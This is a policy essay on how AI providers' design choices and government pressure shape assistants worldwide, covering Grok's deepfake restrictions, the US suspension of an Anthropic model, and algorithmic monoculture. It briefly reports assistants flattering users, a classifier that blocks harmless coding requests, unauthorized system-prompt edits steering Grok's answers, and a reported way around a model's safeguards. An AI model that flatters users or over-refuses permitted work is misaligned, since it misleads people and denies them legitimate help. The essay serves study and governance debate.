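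These images mainly harmed the people shown in them. They did not necessarily give the users who requested them false beliefs or lead those users to act against their own values, so the case is not a clear example of situational disempowerment. It is useful here because many governments were pressuring xAI at once, and the company had to decide which limits to apply worldwide and which to apply only in some countries.

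The governments reacted within days:

- The European Commission called the images illegal, French ministers complained to prosecutors and India demanded an explanation, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* (2026).
- The Commission also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports.
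- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January.
- Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, asked X on 5 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation a week later.
- California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January.

Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and could ask a court to block the site in the UK. But Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, also reports that Ofcom says the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people see in other countries. X would therefore have to choose to make any change worldwide.

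Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok quickly, but users could get round the blocks with a VPN. Both countries restored access after a few weeks, Malaysia later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, once X had promised further safeguards. Neither country had direct control over what Grok did for anyone who reached it from elsewhere.

### What xAI limited, and where

Late on 14 January X announced three limits. It would stop the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. It would block users from generating images of real people in such clothing in places where this was illegal. Only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account, so that the company could identify people who abused it.

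Reports differ on where the first limit applies. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes it as applying to all users, but *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) describes it as applying only where such images are illegal. Kapoor's version fits X's words better, because the company mentioned illegality only when describing the geoblock.

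The policy was announced as worldwide, but it had much less effect at first. On the morning of 15 January, Associated Press reporters found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app, which the limits on the Grok account did not cover. From a free account in California, the reporters also generated pictures of people in bikinis.

The inequality explains part of xAI's choice. The company geoblocked image generation, so it could have geoblocked photo editing too if the cost of separate versions had been its only concern. Allowing the edited photographs anywhere had probably become too damaging to the company, because they showed identifiable victims, many governments considered them illegal, and two had already blocked the service. Pictures generated from written prompts had attracted less attention and were legal in more places, so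 removing them worldwide would have lost xAI more business for less benefit.

This explanation is easy to come up with in hindsight and hard to check, because xAI has not published what either feature earned or what the scandal cost. The feature was probably worth something to the company. Vergnolle contends that its safeguards were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value", and X had advertised Grok as a bolder alternative to other chatbots. Based on engineering costs alone, one would have expected geoblocking for both kinds of image, so the case suggests that public anger and the threat of further blocks can matter more than the cost of a second version.

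The case also isn't a pure Brussels Effect, because the EU was one of several authorities involved. No one outside the company knows whether Indonesia's block, California's investigation or the publicity did most to change its decision. It would be harder to create the same pressure with rules on flattery or dependence, because usually only the user can see the harm, and they may well have enjoyed the conversation. Few countries have made such harm illegal.

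Investigators have been much slower than X's engineers. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its inquiry in October 2026. According to Vergnolle, the Commission had not decided its investigation under the Digital Services Act by early December. The law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but she found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

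Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with the same maximum fines as for its other bans. The ban covers systems sold or used in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, nine of the ten most popular "nudifying" websites in the EU were still accessible there, according to research by a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

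The ban gives websites that offer only the banned function no reason to change their product outside Europe. They have no compliant version to sell, and they can leave Europe and keep operating elsewhere. Almada and Radu had predicted this for prohibited systems in general, because companies can keep selling them wherever they remain legal.

General image generators are different, because they have other uses and their providers want European customers. They can stay on the market if they have "adequate technical safeguards" against such images, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. A provider that trained its model to refuse these requests would probably leave that training in place for everyone. One that relied on a separate filter could switch it off outside the EU, where local law allowed it and if the provider was willing to accept the criticism.

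## Who controls a lever that reaches everyone

xAI restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026 while several governments were demanding action, but the company chose what to change and for whom. Less than a year earlier, someone at xAI had changed what Grok told users about the company's owner, apparently without asking anyone. A worldwide design decision is therefore only as dependable as the people who can change it. They may include individual employees and the provider's home government (that of the state where it has its headquarters, staff and main assets), while users usually have much less say.

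### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

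On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, when answering unrelated questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said someone had bypassed its review process for such changes.

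In July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. This time xAI blamed a faulty update and did not accuse any individual.

| Month in 2025 | What the instructions did | Whom or what xAI blamed | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | A former OpenAI employee | Unclear |
| May | Told Grok to give a particular answer about South Africa | An unnamed person who avoided review | A few hours |
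| July | Encouraged Grok to offend the "politically correct" and match the tone of users' posts | An update that brought back old code | 16 hours |

Grok's May answers about "white genocide" stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives a similar duration. xAI took longer to explain the answers, ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

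If xAI's account is true, one person with the right access could change what Grok told users in every country. If a manager approved the change, a stricter review process would not have stopped it. Outsiders can't tell which happened. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claims about South Africa, and The Decoder described the episode as part of a pattern of steering Grok towards his politics. But a company trying to influence people discreetly probably wouldn't have wanted Grok to bring up those claims when asked about baseball.

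xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July incident followed less than two months later. Publication did let journalists read one of the new instructions, but it didn't prevent the harm.

Published prompts also show only part of what shapes an answer. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden adjustment. A newer version of the model or different search results could also explain the change, and users can't tell which explanation is correct.

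### How states use the hubs of global networks

A provider's home government has power over it that most other governments lack, because it can reach the company's staff and property. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use this kind of power far beyond its borders.

They describe the world economy as a set of networks. Each network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because these offer more partners and more information. Over time a few nodes become hubs that handle most of the traffic. Companies create hubs to save money or win customers, but every hub is in some country, and the government there can exploit it in two ways:

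- The panopticon effect lets a state gather information from what passes through the hub.
- The chokepoint effect lets a state cut others off from the hub, or threaten to.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. When it began operating in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank could hardly leave, because the banks it dealt with were all on SWIFT. Because SWIFT is based near Brussels, the United States could cut anyone off only with European cooperation.

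A state needs both a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the United States could collect information from internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other countries out.

A state that controls a hub could apply pressure even if it had few customers to offer. Under the Brussels Effect, by contrast, the EU can influence a foreign provider because the provider wants European customers. The United States has both kinds of power over the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and in June 2026 it used export controls to do what Farrell and Newman had thought it could not.

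### The suspension of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Sharing was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations.

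Government officials then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and tense calls with Anthropic followed. A senior official described export controls to Politico as "a last resort", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Politico also reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

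The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. As Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

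American citizens could legally have continued to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic could have geoblocked the models if the order had applied only to people outside the United States, but the order also covered foreign citizens inside the country, and an IP address does not reveal citizenship. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the result as tantamount to a blanket ban.

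A provider able to verify citizenship could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that companies consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of AI users. Such checks would make the next order less disruptive at home and perhaps easier for a government to issue.

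Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the reported weakness was narrow, and that other companies' models had the same capabilities. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made similar arguments in an open letter, and more signed later. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent process set out in statute.

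The motives behind the order are still disputed. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had provoked it by emphasising how dangerous Mythos was. The government disclosed no specific threat, so it is hard for outsiders to judge its motives.

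On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The return came with conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff for joint research, and a significant amount of computing power.

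Anthropic also trained a stricter safety classifier while working closely with the government. It acknowledges that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users in Nairobi and Lima therefore got a more restrictive assistant after negotiations between an American company and American officials. Cutting off the model used the chokepoint effect. The new reporting commitments could strengthen the panopticon effect, although Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

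Governments may not need formal orders. Sobhan reports that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. It did so even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The Atlantic Council argues that the United States needs public criteria for suspending a model and a way to appeal. It also recommends that officials send Congress a written finding of harm within 48 hours, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. These rules would make it harder to use a suspension as a bargaining chip, but they would give little protection to users abroad, since American officials would still decide and American legislators would review the decision.

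### Whether substitutes were enough

Fable 5 is a poor example of a single point of failure. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did ChatGPT and Gemini, so most people could have switched to another assistant within minutes. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic harm in Europe because the models were so new that probably no company had built its business around them.

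The loss was greater for anyone who needed the newest model. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that researchers had been studying it and hospitals piloting it. Suspending the model after a year of use, when many organisations had come to depend on it, would have done more damage.

Farrell and Newman's theory excludes markets that have many suppliers and need no shared network. AI assistants partly fit that exception. A bank that leaves SWIFT needs other banks to leave with it, but one person can move from Claude to ChatGPT without persuading anyone else. This should make an AI provider a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT.

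However, the most popular substitutes are under the same government. If an American order covered Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, users abroad would have to turn to Chinese assistants, smaller companies such as France's Mistral, or open-weight models. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* notes that nobody can revoke a model that runs on a user's own hardware. It also cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10% to 30% more. At those rates, an organisation that spends $1 million a year on AI would pay an extra $100,000 to $300,000 to protect itself against a foreign order.

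Even a good substitute may not protect people in the same way. Suppose Anthropic had trained only Fable 5 to hand personal decisions back to users. Someone who moved to Opus 4.8 would still have had a capable assistant, but it might have started writing their messages for them again. To preserve this protection, a backup assistant would need to behave similarly and preferably come from a provider in another country.

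Foreign politicians mostly focused on access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the suspension "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models". Some European lawmakers described America's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". A British government minister told the House of Lords that the country should build AI capabilities that others cannot do without, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Earlier in June, before the order, the European Commission had proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

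Other countries have chokepoints too. American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan by TSMC, which uses machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government that controlled one of these suppliers could retaliate, though this would probably hurt its own companies and make advanced AI more expensive for everyone.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that the United States could eventually allow different countries different versions of the same model. A provider's reach would then depend on American foreign policy. A protective feature available only in the most advanced version might reach Canada but not Kenya, even if the provider wanted to offer it in both.

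### Apple and the British demand for backups

A foreign government can also make demands that reach beyond its borders, but it has less power to impose them. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts most of what a customer stores in iCloud, including backups, so that even Apple can't read it. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such data for customers anywhere in the world. British law generally prevents a company from revealing that it has received such an order.

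Later that month, Apple stopped offering its encrypted backup feature to new users in the UK and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. Customers elsewhere kept it. Apple did not announce a way for the government to read encrypted backups. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users' data.

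Britain's demand therefore weakened protection at home without visibly changing it elsewhere. The government still gained something, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary backups and can hand over their contents in response to a valid legal request. People in France or Brazil kept the feature because Apple confined its response to the UK. Anthropic could not confine its response to the American order in the same way.

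Where the companies are headquartered may not fully explain the difference. Anthropic only had to switch off a product, whereas Apple would have had to create access it regarded as a danger to all its customers. Apple might have found it easier to obey an order to switch off the feature worldwide. The US government also took Apple's side, so a home government can shield a company from foreign pressure as well as apply pressure itself.

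### Political demands on a model's answers

Governments can also influence what an assistant says while leaving it available. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directed federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers.

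The order applies to government purchases and says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A provider could therefore keep one version for federal agencies and another for everyone else, which it could easily do by giving each version separate standing instructions. But if a federal agency objected to something the model learned in training, the provider might prefer to change the model for everyone. Users abroad could then get answers shaped by an American political dispute.

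Government contracts are valuable enough to matter to AI companies. In the same month, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A dispute over a contract can also affect a company's other customers. Kahn reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which stopped defence contractors from using its models for government work. Anthropic is challenging that decision in court.

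A neutrality rule could reduce disempowerment if it stopped assistants from pressing their makers' values on users, but it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. A government that pays for the models has a reason to label its opponents' views as ideology and its own as common sense, and the order gives a politically contested example. A provider that wrote its own standard would be tempted to do the same, and it would not have to explain itself to voters.

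China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek and other Chinese companies train political restrictions into their open-weight models, those restrictions can remain in every downloaded copy, wherever it is run.

Researchers have to run the model themselves to test for this, because a refusal on DeepSeek's own website might come from a separate filter that the company does not distribute with the model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) investigated what they call local censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model. They collected politically sensitive prompts that R1 would not answer but other models would, then varied the wording, context and language. They concluded that DeepSeek had probably introduced the censorship during training.

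The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. The US government has a stake in the result, so independent replication would be useful, but the finding is consistent with the academic work.

Experts can undo a state's influence on an open-weight model by retraining it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. It published the altered model as R1 1776 and said that the model answered questions on these topics without losing its ability to reason. However, someone using an app built on the original R1 may never realise that the model is censored.

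The Chinese government's influence on a downloaded copy ended when DeepSeek published the model, whereas the American government could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone in one evening. Switching from a hosted assistant to a downloaded one protects people from future orders, but the downloaded model still carries the effects of orders given before its release.

### People who had no say

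A provider that makes its assistant hand personal decisions back to users has already decided for them which choices are personal and how much help is too much. If disempowerment means losing influence, a remedy that a few companies choose for billions of people seems to repeat the problem.

This objection applies even if the remedy does no harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Similarly, people may benefit from an honest assistant but still depend on a company that could make it flatter them again next month.

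The comparison has limits, since nobody owns ChatGPT's users and they can close the app. The objection also doesn't show that the remedy would fail to reduce disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it, because their definition doesn't depend on who designed the assistant. The objection is more serious for gradual disempowerment, because a few companies that decide how billions of people get advice may reduce people's collective influence even while improving the advice.

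The most common reply is that users can leave. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to a disappointing organisation. People can go elsewhere (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Exit is fairly easy for chatbot users who can do without the assistant's memory of their earlier conversations, and companies notice when many people leave. But a provider can't tell from departures alone which change people disliked, and a user who leaves one large American provider often moves to another.

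Users can also change a company's decisions by complaining. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models, users complained so strongly that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Many missed GPT-4o's warmer personality, but some were using their influence to recover a model that had been prone to flattery. If people prefer sycophantic answers, as participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did, giving users more say over an assistant may leave them less protected from its influence.

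Users' immediate preferences often differ from the ones they would endorse on reflection, and Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted what they had sent. A provider might make this point in reply, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who wants to overrule people for their own good. Exit and voice also do little for people who never chose the assistant, such as an applicant whom an employer rejects with its help.

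Providers could instead ask the public before deciding. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and researchers used it to train an experimental model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed parts of its Model Spec in response.

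These exercises show that a company can gather public views and use them in training. They transferred little control, because the company still chose the participants and questions and could ignore the answers. A thousand Americans also cannot represent an assistant's users in India or Brazil. Consultation would change who holds power only if the results were binding. Meta's Oversight Board is a limited example of this. It can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, but Meta funds it and can reject its recommendations on broader policy.

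Defenders of design can also point out that laws often bind people who never voted for them. If a provider applies an EU rule worldwide, Peruvians live with a decision by the European Parliament, in which they have no representatives. The American order of June 2026 similarly affected British researchers. Lack of consent is therefore a problem for any cross-border decision, whether by a legislature or a company.

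But the European rule is the less bad of the two. Europeans can read it, challenge it in court and vote out the politicians who adopted it, so at least some of the people affected have a say. A provider's users have none of these rights over its training decisions. Peru can also pass its own law if it dislikes the European one, although a country of its size may struggle to make a foreign provider obey. The Fable 5 order lacked some of the usual advantages of law, since officials gave no public reasons and settled the matter in private.

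A provider could meet part of the objection by making its assistant hand back personal decisions by default, explain what it is doing, and let users switch the behaviour off. Most users would probably keep the default, so the company would still have considerable influence over them, and some of those who most needed protection would turn it off. But an adult who wanted a finished message to an ex-partner could get one without finding another assistant.

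## How one error becomes everyone's error

People who find ChatGPT too flattering can switch to another assistant, but the new one may not flatter them any less. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary models tend to side with users more than human advisers do, so a user could try several assistants and keep hearing much the same thing.

This is a correlated failure, in which substitutes exist but fail together, usually for a shared reason. A single point of failure has no substitute. A hospital with only one generator has a single point of failure. If it had three generators in a flood-prone basement, it would risk a correlated failure instead. The suspension of Fable 5 was neither, because other assistants kept working.

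Models from different AI providers can make the same errors because the providers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and compete for users who like to be agreed with. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. The term originally described many people or institutions relying on the same model, which exposes them all to the same errors. Many researchers now also apply it to separate models that share training data or other components.

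### One decision or ten

Suppose one provider decides how its assistant gives personal advice to a billion people, with a 10% chance that the decision is wrong and harms all of them. If ten providers or governments each decided for 100 million people instead, with the same chance of error, the expected number of people harmed would be the same, 100 million.

The spread of outcomes is much wider with one decision than with ten. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the average. For one decision, it is the number of people affected multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of error, so it is 1 billion × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 300 million. For ten independent decisions, it is 100 million × √(10 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 95 million. The single decision has a 90% chance of harming nobody and a 10% chance of harming everybody. With ten decisions, there is a 65% chance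 that at least one group is harmed, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them are.

Decisions by different providers are unlikely to be fully independent. If r is the correlation between any two of the ten, the standard deviation becomes

100 million × √(0.9 × (1 + 9r))

The 9 appears because each decision has nine others that may go wrong with it.

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
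|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 million | 10 |
| 0.1 | 131 million | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 222 million | 1.8 |
| 1 | 300 million | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten decision-makers spread risk only about as well as two independent ones would. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes almost half the diversity.

The spread matters little if people can easily undo the harm, so a provider that makes hundreds of small mistakes and corrects each one can reasonably focus on the average. It matters much more when harm is hard to undo, because later good decisions can't make up for it and recovery may depend on people who escaped it. Suppose harm becomes permanent if it affects more than half of users at once, because too few others are left to recognise the mistake and press for a correction. The single decision then has a 10% chance of causing permanent harm, compared with about one in 7,000 for ten independent decisions.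 The threshold is invented, but gradual disempowerment could work similarly, since people who have lost their influence over the economy and the state are less able to regain it.

The example favors the ten decision-makers because it assumes each is as competent as the single provider. If the provider had only a 2% chance of error, its decision would harm 20 million people on average, compared with 100 million for the ten decision-makers. Dividing up decisions also works badly when one failure endangers everyone. If an assistant might help someone create a dangerous virus, having ten decision-makers is worse because any one of them could make the error that allows it.

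### A better tool that makes everyone worse off

The people harmed in this example don't affect one another, but employers competing for the same applicants do. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can then cause losses even when nothing goes wrong with it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list with the same mistakes, and the firm that chooses second has to take whomever the algorithm ranked second.

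Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however good the recruiters are, there is a somewhat better algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did, but that leaves both worse off than if they had both relied on recruiters. The proof requires two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list is better, on average, than the person in second place on that list.
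2. A firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The first condition gives the second firm a reason to want a fresh opinion. The firm is like a committee that has filled one post and has another to fill. The committee could hire its runner-up, but it would do better to rank the remaining candidates from scratch the next day.

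Three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm, are enough to produce the effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each wrongly ordered pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for the recruiters and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

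| | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and get 2.236 each. They would have got 2.241 each if neither had used it.

The loss in this example is only about a quarter of 1%, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much more accurate. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that in a more general version of the model, firms that choose their tools freely always achieve at least half of the best possible total, though losing half would still be serious.

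A provider that tests its assistant on one user at a time could miss this kind of loss. Advice to retrain as an electrician might be excellent for any one person but poor if a million people receive it in the same month.

### Rejected by everyone

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured losses to employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at the applicants, and proposed a way to measure how often every decision-maker fails the same person:

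H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' failure rates)

If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, all three will reject 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). H is the share that all three actually reject divided by this expected share. If all three reject the same 4%, H is 5. If they use the same algorithm with the same pass mark, they all reject the same 20% and H is 25. Dividing by the expected share separates shared failure from ordinary inaccuracy, so even very accurate systems can have a high H.

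Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably shared more failures on three datasets used to study fairness. Results were mixed for models that shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Adding a small new component to an unchanged foundation model consistently produced more shared failures than retraining the foundation model. Businesses that build on the same provider's model may therefore share fewer of its errors if they adapt it thoroughly. However, the study tested older and much smaller models than today's assistants.

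A gap in shared training data can make every model fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of a small group of qualified people who are absent from the data. Several models may each be accurate overall and still all reject someone from this group. If the group makes up one in 10,000 people, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data.

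Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by people missing from the data from errors caused by randomness in training. Training again on the same data can reduce shared errors of the random kind, because another run may get the case right, but it can't supply the missing information. A provider that trained five versions of its assistant only on English-language break-ups would probably still not learn how Burmese speakers handle them.

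Shared errors don't necessarily leave more people without a job, however. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of applicants who miss out. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model that helped start the debate. When two firms use the same ranking, an applicant whom the first turns down may be the second's top remaining choice, because the first has already hired the person ranked above her. With different algorithms, an applicant whom every firm ranks second could still get no job if each firm has a different favourite.

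Hedden and Raghavan accept that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share that bias. But a group can lose out under 90 algorithms even if none of them ranks it last. They conclude that monoculture could make a group more likely to be excluded, less likely, or neither, depending on how the algorithms behave.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing for jobs, university places and other things in fixed supply, but it doesn't apply to advice. If every assistant encourages a user's delusion, no other user gets a more truthful answer as a result. The total number of people misled can rise or fall, so avoiding a shared error does some good overall. Hedden and Raghavan themselves limit their argument about exclusion to settings like hiring.

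### Do today's assistants make the same mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events in 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error was the difference between its estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was nearly the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

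This correlation probably overstates how similar the models are, because when something unexpected happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The models were also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users, so asking all three would have been a poor substitute for using that forecast.

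Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus forecast before the launch with the forecast from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth accounted for this. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. It also covered unusually skilled forecasters and began only two months after the launch, when few of them can have come to rely on ChatGPT.

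Even before ChatGPT, people tended to be wrong about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, someone who asks an assistant to check a common misjudgment may get it repeated back and mistake that for independent confirmation.

Such findings can depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly should be both right or both wrong on 68% of them if their results are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the others right, they should match on 76% of all questions. This is true even if their results on the harder half are independent, because both models find the same questions easy.

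*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large sets of test results, covering 72 and 451 language models, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement reported in earlier research shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have little in common, and the similarities appeared only after they added models from other developers.

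Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure where it is most complete. Jo and colleagues still found some monoculture in the larger set, where models seemed to cluster by developer or model family rather than by the subjects they were good at. A shared error harms users equally whether it comes from a common blind spot or a hard question, but the remedy depends on the cause. A wider choice of models can help with a blind spot but may not help with a question that none of them can answer.

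### What happens when the models act

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 AI agents each chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Each company had a daily capacity and raised its prices when demand exceeded it.

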